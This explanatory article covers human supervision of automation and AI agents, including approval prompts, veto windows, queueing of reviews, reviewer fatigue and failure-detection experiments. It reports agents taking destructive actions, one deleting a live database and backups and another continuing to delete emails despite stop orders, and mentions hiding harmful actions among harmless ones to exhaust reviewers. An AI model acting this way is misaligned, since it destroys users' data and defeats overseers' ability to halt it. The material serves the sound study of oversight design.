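# Human supervision of fast automation: in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

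## What supervisory control is and where the human can stand

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes occasionally, while the system does the task. Pilots do this whenever the autopilot is flying, and so do operators in power stations and chemical plants. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have examined supervisory control since the 1960s. Much of their writing is about the problem that machines often act faster than the people in charge of them can think. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser.

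Suppose a programmer asks an agent to free up space on a server. The agent finds a large folder called "old-backups" and prepares the command to delete it.

If the programmer is in the loop, the agent displays the command and waits for approval. (This request is called a permission prompt; Anthropic's coding agent uses them.) If the programmer has gone to lunch, the command doesn't run and the folder stays in place. If the programmer is on the loop, the agent runs the command without asking, while the programmer watches the log and can press a stop key. In this case, the folder is deleted if the programmer is at lunch, because nobody is there to stop the command.

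"Out of the loop" can mean that nobody could have intervened, for example because the deletion took half a second or happened at three in the morning. It can also describe a programmer who is formally in the loop but has stopped paying attention and, after approving forty harmless actions that day, types yes without reading the folder's name.

### From remote arms to autopilots

The idea of supervisory control grew out of the practical problem of handling radioactive material from a distance. Around 1945 an engineer named Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, developed mechanical arms that let an operator do this from outside a shielded cell. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan tells the story in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*. Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the arms' tapes and cables, and closed-circuit television replaced the cell's window,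 so the operator could sit at any distance.

A radio signal needs about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so an operator on Earth who steers a robot arm there sees every movement late. If the operator steers continuously, this delay leads to overcorrection. Operators can avoid that by making a small move, waiting to see the result and moving again, but forty such moves add more than a minute and a half of waiting. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan showed that the person could instead send a goal to a computer at the far end, which would pursue it using its own sensors and report back. Sheridan adds that this arrangement helped even without a delay, when the arm had to react faster than a distant operator could to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object. From the beginning, then, the machine handled the parts of the job that were too fast for a person.

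An autopilot fits the same description. The pilot sets a heading and an altitude, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. In the last phase, researchers turned to computers that help operators make decisions and then carry out those decisions. By then the term "supervisory control" covered ships, spacecraft, oil refineries and factory robots as well as remote arms.

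*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 workshop of nine specialists, gives a strict and a broad definition of supervisory control. Under the strict definition, the computer closes its own control loop. It acts, measures the result and acts again, with only blanket authorization from the supervisor. The broad definition also includes computers that turn a command into detailed actions, or raw data into a readable display, without immediate feedback. An agent that runs a command, reads the error message and tries a different command meets the strict definition. The supervisor may be unable to tell which definition a computer meets, since everything the supervisor sees or does passes through the computer.

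The name comes from the office. A boss gives general directions, the staff work out the details, and later the staff boil the results down to a summary. Bosses who delegate accept that they will not know everything, and Sheridan and Hennessy regard the same ignorance as unavoidable with machines: the system is too complex, and does too much by itself, for one person to be aware of every event in it. They list five tasks that remain:

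1. Plan: decide what the computer should do, and set subgoals.
2. Instruct: turn the plan into commands or a program.
3. Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene: break in to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency by hand.
5. Learn: draw on the experience to plan better next time.

These tasks happen on different timescales. Monitoring and adjusting follow each other with little or no delay, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer interval, and lessons take longer still to reach the next plan. In the simplest intervention in the workshop report, a lift attendant sees a passenger about to step in while the doors are closing and presses the "door open" button. The attendant only has to make one observation and press one button, but must do so before the doors close.

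*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984), another paper from the same year, gives a slightly different list, with a separate entry for discovering that the machine has failed or finished. This addition is useful because a person can monitor a screen for hours without noticing either.

### Ten levels, and the three that matter most

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a ten-level scale of how much the machine does before it involves the person. They developed it for underwater vehicles and their manipulators, but it is still used today. The list below summarizes the levels.

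| Level | What the computer does | What is left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the decision | Deciding everything |
| 2–4 | Lists options, narrows them down or recommends one | Choosing |
| 5 | Carries out its choice if the person approves | Saying yes |
| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the person stops it in the time allowed | Saying no, soon enough |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | Reading the report and repairing damage |
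| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Knowing when to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own rules call for it | Waiting to hear |
| 10 | Decides and acts without the person | Nothing |

Most arguments about human oversight concern levels 5, 6 and 7. At level 5, the system acts only if the supervisor approves, an arrangement called management by consent. A slow supervisor delays the work but still makes the decision. The delay is annoying and sometimes dangerous, as in missile defence, where the crew has little time to think.

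At level 6, the computer announces an action and carries it out unless the person objects in time. This is management by exception, and the time allowed for objecting is the veto window. To supervise effectively, the person must be able to notice the announcement, understand it and object before the window closes. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes two modes of the American Patriot air defence system. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. Cummings and colleagues consider that too short to sort out false radar targets and also establish whether an aircraft is friendly.

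At level 7, the agent informs the human only after acting, so the human can't prevent the action. If the agent reports that it has deleted "old-backups", the value of the report depends on whether anyone can restore the folder. Level 7 may be sensible for actions that are easy to undo, but with a missile, the human would only learn of a launch they couldn't reverse.

A single level can be misleading, though. Later researchers split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each stage its own level. The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does across all four stages. A programmer who must approve every command works at level 5 for actions, but the agent may already have done all the searching and analysis. Unless the programmer opens the folder, they have to judge the deletion from the agent's own account of what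 the folder contains, which makes their approval a weaker check than you would expect at level 5.

A lower level of automation does not always make a system safer. Cummings and colleagues say that with too much automation, people lose their skills, lose track of events and need a long time to diagnose a failure and take over. They also say that with too little, routine work under time pressure overloads people, their judgments become inconsistent, and they still get bored and complacent.

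### Two meanings of "out of the loop"

Military and policy writers use the loop to describe what a system permits. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into three categories. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input. Human Rights Watch (2013) matches the US Defense Department directive's term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" to the on-the-loop category, and notes that the directive's wider term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons.

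The vocabulary is older than the debate about weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces it to a review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty completed for NASA in 1965, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. "On the loop" came later, and speed was a large part of its appeal. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US Northern Command, told a Senate committee that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that decisions could keep pace with events.

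DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Defense Department to drop the whole scheme. One complaint is that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. The more serious complaint is that the terms set no threshold for how much the human must contribute. A person who studies a decision for an hour and a person who clicks "approve" without looking both count as in the loop.

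The first complaint is fairly easy to answer by specifying which action the person is in or out of the loop for. The programmer who ordered the clean-up was in the loop for the clean-up and may have been out of it for the deletion. The second complaint has no such answer within the policy terms, because it concerns the state of the person and those terms describe the arrangement.

Psychologists also use these terms to describe the person's state. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) cites an early use in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, which described situations where the controller "could be left out of the loop" while a computer directed the planes. Experiments in the following years suggested that people in this position notice changes later and recover less well than people who keep control. By 2018 the term was used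 so loosely that researchers and car makers from Europe, North America and Japan had formed a working group to define it, and found that they disagreed about what the loop was.

Merat and colleagues settled on two questions, whether the driver is physically controlling the car and whether the driver is monitoring the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop, and one who only monitors is on the loop. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, even one who has both hands on the wheel but is thinking about something else. The researchers treat these states as regions on a continuum. Monitoring requires the driver to look at the road and understand how the situation will develop.

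By this standard, the programmer at the permission prompt was never in the loop, because the agent was doing the task. The programmer was at best on the loop, and was out of it after forty unread approvals. Under the policy definition, the same programmer was in the loop throughout, because nothing happened without their approval. Both classifications are correct, but an organisation that writes "human in the loop" into its rules ensures only that the policy definition is met. Human Rights Watch recognised this gap in 2012. It counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was formally on the loop but supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of it.

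### The vocabulary of losing track

Five terms describe how somebody who is present can miss what matters. The first is situation awareness, which is what the person loses. The usual definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, is perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. The programmer may perceive that a command deletes a folder, understand that the folder holds the only copy of last year's records, and foresee that an audit will need them. Missing any one of the three is enough to make the programmer wrongly approve the command.

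Vigilance decrement means that people become less likely to detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. It affects even people who are trying hard, so telling them to pay attention is a poor remedy.

Complacency means checking automation less than its real failure rate warrants, usually after a run of successes. Someone who rarely checks a machine that almost never fails may therefore be behaving sensibly. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that operators act on how trustworthy they perceive the automation to be, whatever its actual trustworthiness. An operator who trusts it too little spends time checking low-level functions and may end up preferring to do the job by hand.

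Automation bias is accepting a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a programmer might read the machine's recommendation, "old-backups, safe to delete", and accept it without opening the folder. Complacency, by contrast, is failing to look at what the machine is doing.

Researchers measure out-of-the-loop performance loss, in which people who had been monitoring the automation detect failures or recover from them more slowly, or less well, than people who had been doing the task themselves.

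### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants such as refineries and power stations, explains why these lapses are hard to prevent through design. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable may automate as much as possible, leaving the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These include handling abnormal conditions that nobody could specify in advance. The operator must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

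Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. When that operator takes control, something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions, which require more skill than average. Knowledge fades too, because people more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

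Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this and must at first act on very little information.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to hopeless, although it looks like the easier duty. When very little happens on a display, people can watch it effectively for only about half an hour. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, and then somebody must notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Even for an attentive operator, Bainbridge called monitoring the computer's decisions "an impossible task". The plant has a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more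 factors, so a person cannot check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Even that judgment is doubtful if human judgment was inadequate for making the decisions in the first place.

Bainbridge's case is mostly argument. It draws on earlier studies of skill, memory and vigilance, and reports no comparison of the same operators before and after automation. Bainbridge acknowledges that the argument is limited where alarms are frequent, because operators there get plenty of practice. The problem grows as the automation improves, and the most successful systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

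There is a limit to how fast training can make an operator, however, and Bainbridge sorted failures by how much time they leave to respond. If a process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If there is less time, responses that the operator has practiced on a realistic simulator may keep the process stable while they work out what is wrong. A failure that unfolds within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the plant.

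## Models of the time needed to approve or stop an action

Bainbridge's advice about fast failures depends on how long a person needs to respond. To stop an action in progress, the supervisor has to notice it, understand it, decide to stop it and give the order, and then the system has to halt. The stop is useful only if all of this fits into the time available:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(halt) < T

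T is the time budget, which runs from the first sign of trouble to the moment when intervention no longer helps. The last delay on the left, between the order and the halt, is the stop latency.

Suppose the agent starts deleting a folder called "old-backups" while the programmer watches the log. The programmer notices the command after 10 seconds, takes 15 more to work out that the folder holds the only copy of last year's records, decides to stop the agent in 3 and presses the stop key in 2. The agent halts one second later, 31 seconds after the deletion began. If the full deletion takes a minute, about half the files survive. If it takes nine seconds, the files are gone before the programmer notices the command, so a better stop key would not help.

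*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public databases. In one, a coding agent deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its volume-level backups, in roughly nine seconds. In another, the owner of an email inbox saw an agent begin deleting her messages and repeatedly ordered it to stop from her phone. The orders had no effect, and by the time she got to her computer and killed the process, more than 200 emails were permanently lost. She had understood the problem and acted on it, but the stop latency was too long to prevent the loss.

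Wang and colleagues count 60 incidents in which a failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to prevent its immediate effect. In 54 of the 60, the system was working with high autonomy. The databases collect publicly reported cases, so these numbers don't measure how often agents in ordinary use act too fast for their supervisors to stop them.

Engineers can measure and shorten stop latency. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output across the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the control system goes down. That is quick for a large computing operation, but the PocketOS deletion took only slightly more than a quarter of that time. The 35 seconds also exclude the time a person or monitoring program takes to decide to intervene.

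Some of the stages can be skipped. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar sequence (detect, understand, decide, intervene), but notes that the steps may overlap and that an automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem. For example, a rule can halt any agent after its hundredth deletion, though it will also halt some agents that were deleting the right files.

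### Why reaction times are only a lower bound

In the laboratory, people press a key about a fifth of a second after a light comes on. If there are several lights with a key for each, they take longer, and each doubling of the number of choices adds a roughly constant amount of time, a relationship psychologists call Hick's law. These results don't establish that a supervisor needs only a second or so to stop a machine.

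Laboratory reaction-time tasks leave out most of what a supervisor has to do. The participant is waiting for a light, knows what it means and has learned which key to press. A programmer watching a log first has to notice that a delete command needs a reaction, and the command looks much like the harmless ones around it. Drivers taking back control of an automated car need longer than a laboratory reaction time, even though they get a warning and have only one road to watch.

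Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured where the time goes. Twelve participants, most of them with piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, but unexpected events forced the operator to change their plans. The software recorded three kinds of delay:

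- 81.5 seconds on average between selecting a drone in trouble and sending it a solution.
- 35.0 seconds on average in which a drone waited while the operator finished with another one.
- 263.7 seconds on average in which a drone needed attention and the operator, who was doing nothing else, had not realised it.

These averages are probably totals for a 30-minute session, not delays for single problems, since they agree with the shares of total waiting time that Cummings and Mitchell report. They therefore can't be used directly in the veto condition. The time lost to not noticing a problem, which reaction-time experiments don't measure, was more than three times the time spent solving it. This lost time also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 239.7 seconds, and twelve people are too few to estimate it precisely.

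### What happens when the supervisor is late

An organisation choosing between management by consent and management by exception is deciding whether the system should wait or act when nobody answers.

In *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, Besanson (2026) argues that a request should be refused if no one answers it in time. In the worked example, an agent must wait for a manager's approval before placing a purchase order of €50,000 or more. If no manager answers within 600 seconds, the system treats the order as denied. Besanson objects that approving unanswered requests by default would remove the check whenever reviewers are overloaded, which is when requests are most likely to go unanswered.

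This seems right for purchase orders, where a lost order costs some money and has to be attempted again. It is less clearly right where doing nothing is dangerous. An agent trying to cut off an intruder's access to a server should perhaps not wait ten minutes and then give up. In such cases the designer needs to consider whether a mistaken action or a mistaken failure to act would be easier to undo.

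A longer veto window makes management by exception safer, but if the supervisor cannot release an action early, every action must wait for the whole window, even a harmless one. With a ten-minute window, management by exception can be slower than management by consent, where the agent can proceed as soon as the supervisor approves, which may take only 20 seconds.

### Requests as a queue

The veto condition treats each action as if the supervisor had nothing else to do. A supervisor with several agents also has to get through the requests that arrived first. If N agents each send r requests a minute, and a careful review takes s minutes, then the supervisor's load is

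load = N × r × s

A load of 0.5 means reviewing takes half the supervisor's time. At loads above 1, requests arrive faster than the supervisor can review them, and the backlog grows without limit.

If each agent sends one request every two minutes and a review takes 20 seconds, six agents send three requests a minute, which takes all of the supervisor's time. Ten agents send five requests a minute while the supervisor can clear three, a load of 1.67. After an hour, 120 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait 40 minutes.

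You might conclude that five agents are fine, since the supervisor would be free for ten seconds in every minute. The trouble is that requests don't arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, which mathematicians call M/M/1, requests arrive at random, review times vary randomly around their average, and one reviewer takes the requests in order. The average wait before a review begins is

wait = s × load / (1 − load)

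With five agents the load is 5/6, so the average wait is five times the length of a review, or 100 seconds. The table gives the results for other numbers of agents. Its last column assumes a 30-second veto window (the length Cummings and Mitchell used) and a supervisor who reviews every request in order, including those whose window has closed.

| Agents | Load | Average wait before review | Reviews not finished within 30 seconds |
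|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 10 seconds | 37% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 20 seconds | 47% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 40 seconds | 61% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 100 seconds | 78% |
| 6 | 1.00 | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |
| 10 | 1.67 | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

With five agents and management by exception, nearly 80 percent of actions go ahead before the supervisor has finished reviewing them, even though the supervisor is working hard and still has some free time. With Besanson's 600 seconds, fewer than 1 percent would go ahead before the review was finished.

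Besanson uses the general version of this model, with any number of reviewers, and sets a condition that the average wait must be shorter than the period in which someone can still undo the action without mounting costs. Otherwise, the organisation has to hire reviewers, change which actions it sends them, or block those actions. When two reviewers share one queue from ten agents, each still has a load of 0.83, but the average wait falls from 100 seconds to about 45, because one can take the next request while the other is stuck on a hard one.

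Besanson's condition is too weak, though, because the average wait can be acceptable even when many requests take too long. If an action can be undone for 120 seconds, five agents with one reviewer pass the test with 20 seconds to spare, but 37 percent of requests take longer than 120 seconds once the review itself is included. A designer who cares about the worst actions should limit the share of late reviews.

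Variation in review times matters as much as their average. *Queue & AI* (2026) applies standard queueing formulas to teams that handle some tasks by hand and check AI output for others, and finds that AI can reduce the average human time per task while lengthening the average wait. Suppose the supervisor of five agents spends 5 seconds on nine reviews in ten and 155 seconds on the tenth. The average review still takes 20 seconds, but by the same formulas the average wait rises from 100 seconds to about 300, because other requests wait behind each hard case. Careful oversight can therefore lengthen waits, since a good reviewer should spend far longer on suspicious requests than on routine ones.

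Mistakes that the reviewer misses create more work later. In *Queue & AI*, an overloaded team benefits from AI only if checking the output and redoing whatever the errors spoil takes less human time than doing the task by hand. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of software teams, includes a similar feedback. Agents ask for human help more often as the software accumulates debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder, so a team that falls behind on quality gets more requests. Requests that people don't resolve in one period are added to the next period's backlog.

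The backlog grows without limit only if agents keep working and making requests while earlier ones wait. An agent under strict management by consent may instead stop until it gets an answer. Ten such agents can never have more than ten requests waiting, but their idle time grows. In the example, each agent would spend about a minute and a half waiting for each answer, or more than 40 percent of its time. Nothing dangerous gets through, but the delay gives the agents' owner a strong reason to switch the prompts off.

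### How many robots one person can run

Robotics researchers had worked on this problem long before anyone had ten coding agents. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to get it working properly again. The formula is

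fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

A robot that runs alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention gives a fan-out of 7. This is one more than the six agents above because the robot stops while the person deals with it. A full cycle therefore lasts 140 seconds, enough time for seven interactions.

Olsen and Goodrich illustrate neglect time with a robot that travels in the compass direction the user sets until it reaches a tree or a rock. Slowing the robot down increases its neglect time, so it needs less attention, but it also gets less done. They also imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the user is worse off. Greater autonomy raises fan-out only if the interactions don't become correspondingly longer.

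In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood expected real fan-out to fall short of the formula for several reasons. Robots get in each other's way, or the task has too few targets to occupy them. The user has to remember what each robot was doing, so every interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows. Interaction time is also hard to observe because most of it is thinking, and a researcher can't tell whether someone staring at a screen is planning a route or daydreaming. Olsen and Wood therefore measured fan-out and the robots' activity time, and used the formula to calculate the interaction effort.

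Cummings and Mitchell thought the formula too generous for a different reason: it has no waiting in it. The moment a robot needs help, the person is assumed to be there. They added a waiting time (WT), made up of the time a vehicle spends in the queue and the time in which the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the robot above waits 40 seconds on average before the person turns to it, its fan-out falls from 7 to 3.

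The waiting times came from their drone experiment. The twelve participants used four versions of the planning software, with three people using each. One version showed the schedule as a table of text and another as a graphical timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them. The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. In the busier of two scenarios, adding the waiting times cut the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software.

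The cut was 36 percent for the version with the veto, which should have removed most of the queue. The operators no longer had to fire the weapons, but they still had to spot drones that were flying into danger, and they missed some. The version with warnings and suggestions was meant to save attention, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the future schedule that they neglected drones that needed immediate help.

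Only three people tested each version, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The fan-out figures were calculated from the formula, not observed, because everyone supervised four drones. Cummings and colleagues do report some direct evidence of a limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise. In an experiment with simulated Tomahawk missiles, operators performed markedly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, even though they only made high-level plans and did not steer the missiles by hand. The paper also cites studies of air traffic control that found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft.

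*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) points out that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long the person thinks it can. People interrupt a robot needlessly if they underestimate it and leave it stuck if they overestimate it. In the study, both of the commonly used fan-out models predicted more robots than people could handle. For supervisors of AI agents, this corrected account is probably more important than the original, since users have little basis for judging how long to leave a new agent alone.

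### A reviewer who gets tired

The supervisor of ten agents can easily keep up by spending less than 12 seconds on each request, which brings the load below 1 and stops the backlog from growing. But the reviews are then no longer careful. The queueing formulas don't measure this, because they count a request as dealt with whether or not anybody read it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more than people can properly review. Repeated requests make reviewers less careful until they approve by reflex, possibly long before any failure reveals the problem.

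Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds this approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more and more permission prompts, into a model. A program called a guard gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run immediately, and the guard sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action, and depends on how many reviews, ℓ, the reviewer has already done:

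r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews up to which the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until the chance levels off at 20 percent. For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches 60 percent of dangerous actions at 45 reviews and 20 percent from 65 onwards.

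Suppose that a dangerous action arrives after 65 harmless ones. If the guard sends every action to this reviewer, the reviewer is exhausted by the time the dangerous one arrives and misses it four times in five. If the guard lets 45 of the harmless actions run without review, the dangerous one comes up after only 20 reviews and the reviewer catches it. But the guard might also wrongly let the dangerous action run, in which case no human sees it. Raising the threshold therefore reduces misses by a tired reviewer but increases misses by the guard, so the safest setting may be an intermediate one. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a harmful action among harmless ones.

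Turan tested this on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. Turan deliberately included many difficult cases, among them disguised attacks and harmless commands that look alarming. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and Anthropic's Haiku language model scored the rest. Turan then simulated different thresholds at three levels of reviewer capacity.

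| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was worse in all three cases. When Turan instead assumed a perfect reviewer, and counted letting through an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy was to send almost everything. The case for sending less therefore depends entirely on the assumption that the reviewer tires.

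Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. Fatigue alone would not produce it. If the guard picked actions at random, sending more of them for review would always catch more dangerous ones, because even the most exhausted reviewer in the model catches one dangerous action in five, while an unreviewed action always gets through. Sending fewer actions for review helps only if the guard can distinguish harmless actions from dangerous ones. Turan's guard was rather bad at this, and had to flag practically every safe action to avoid missing any dangerous ones, but it was still accurate enough that reviewing 64 percent of actions worked better than reviewing all of them.

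The percentages don't show how many prompts a real system should send. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, far more than one would hope for from a working agent, and even at the best setting between 22 and 56 percent of the dangerous actions got through. The labels are also debatable. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 actions safe, while the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. Turan used no human reviewers, and every result comes from the same 125 actions.

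The biggest gap is the fatigue curve. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. They presumably also recover after a night's sleep, which the formula doesn't allow for. A reviewer might tire faster on long stretches of harmless requests than on a varied mixture, but the formula counts every review the same. Turan proposes fitting the curve to real people. Until somebody does, modellers have to choose a figure for a human reviewer's capacity themselves.

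Turan's model also leaves out time. Reviews are instant, requests never pile up and no veto window closes, so the model covers careless reviews but not late ones. The queueing models account for delay but assume the reviewer is never careless. A person supervising ten agents can be both late and careless, and hurrying to keep up is one of the likelier causes of carelessness.

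## Laboratory experiments on noticing and recovering from automation failures

Turan had to assume a curve for how a reviewer's attention declines, but psychologists have been measuring people who supervise automation since the 1960s. In a typical experiment, some people do a task and others watch a machine do it. When something goes wrong, the researchers record whether people notice, how long they take and how well they perform afterwards. Noticing and recovering are different abilities, and some experiments test only one.

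Researchers have proposed four reasons why watchers might do worse:

- Lapsed attention: they aren't looking.
- Passive processing: they are looking, but they don't think the situation through because something else is making the decisions.
- Poorer feedback: they get less information than a person working the controls.
- Lost skill: they have forgotten how to do the task, or never learned.

The remedy depends on which of these explanations is right. An alarm helps a pilot who is looking elsewhere, but it does little for one who no longer knows how to fly the aircraft.

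### Feedback through the hand

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, showed five student pilots a target wandering around a small screen. In one condition, the student used a control stick to follow the target with a cursor. In the other, a simulated autopilot moved the cursor while the student watched. Occasionally the computer changed how the cursor responded to its controls. Normally the stick mostly set the cursor's speed. After the change it mostly set the acceleration, which made the cursor slow to start and hard to stop. Students pressed a trigger when they noticed the change. If they did not press it within six seconds, the computer restored the normal behaviour and the researchers counted a miss.

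Wickens and Kessel adjusted the autopilot for each student so that it followed the target about as well as that student did. Each student faced 30 changes while steering and 30 while watching. In other trials, mixed in with these, the students had an extra task for the other hand, at two levels of difficulty.

All five students responded faster when they were steering than when they were watching. Wickens and Kessel describe them as only slightly less accurate when steering, which is fair for their main measure of accuracy because it also accounts for false alarms, but the raw detection rates differed much more. Without the extra task, the students caught an average of 48 percent of the changes while steering and 69 percent while watching, and every one of them caught more while watching. False alarms were about equally common in the two conditions. With the harder version of the extra task,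 the detection rates fell to 35 percent while steering and 52 percent while watching.

Both results probably occurred because people adapt when they steer. When the cursor became sluggish, the students began to move the stick differently within a second or two. They could feel this change in their own movements, which gave them a cue that the watchers lacked. Detections while steering came in quickly at first, then slowed abruptly a little over a second after the change, a break that did not appear in the watchers' detections.

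Correcting well for a fault can also hide it from the person at the controls. Adapting kept the cursor closer to the target, so a student who missed the early cue had less error to see afterwards. The autopilot did not adapt, so the error grew on the screen, where a patient watcher could eventually spot it.

The evidence that the students used cues from their hands is modest. While they were steering, the size of the error on the screen best predicted a fast response, followed by the speed of the stick. These two and a third measure together accounted for only about 27 percent of the variation in response times. Wickens and Kessel did not run a more direct test, in which the feel of the stick changed while the picture stayed the same.

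Two earlier experiments had produced opposite results. Young found that watchers took two to five times as long as controllers to detect a change. Ephrath, using a simulated landing, found that watchers were faster and missed fewer failures, and attributed this largely to the extra work of controlling the aircraft. Wickens and Kessel added their extra task partly to test that explanation. The task made detection worse in both conditions, but controllers were still faster.

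They suggest that the kind of failure mattered more. Young changed how the system responded, so controllers had to steer differently and could feel the change. Ephrath's failures pushed the aircraft gradually off its path, and a pilot can correct that drift without steering differently. If they are right, manual control gives early warning of some faults but none of others.

In Wickens and Kessel's experiment, a failure occurred about every 30 seconds, and the students knew to expect it. Few real supervisors are so well prepared, so the detection rates in both conditions are probably higher than they would be in practice.

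### Skill that carries over from steering to watching

The same five students had both steered and watched, so they could use what they had learned from steering when they watched. To separate steering from watching, Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, repeated the experiment with 18 students in three equal groups. One group steered for three days and then watched for three, another watched first and then steered, and the third watched for all six days.

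They combined speed and accuracy into one score:

score = 10 × A − latency

A measures accuracy, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection, and latency is the response time in seconds. A student who detected changes perfectly and instantly would score 10, and one who guessed after five seconds would score 0.

This time the students who steered were both faster and more accurate than those who watched. Their advantage in the combined score was about five times as large as in the first experiment, though the exact multiple depends on treating one second as equal to 0.1 of accuracy, which Kessel and Wickens admit is somewhat arbitrary. Watchers did about as well as before, and the whole increase came from better detection by those who steered. Kessel and Wickens suspect that in the first experiment, watching had taught students to rely on what they saw, which distracted them from what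 they felt when they steered.

The results from the groups that switched tasks are more relevant to staffing a control room. Students who had steered for three days were better at watching than students who were new to it. Students who had watched for three days before steering had at most a small advantage, which was gone by the second day.

Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, conclude that people with manual experience of a system use different cues to monitor it than people without that experience. This fits Bainbridge's worry about future operators who will never have run their plants by hand.

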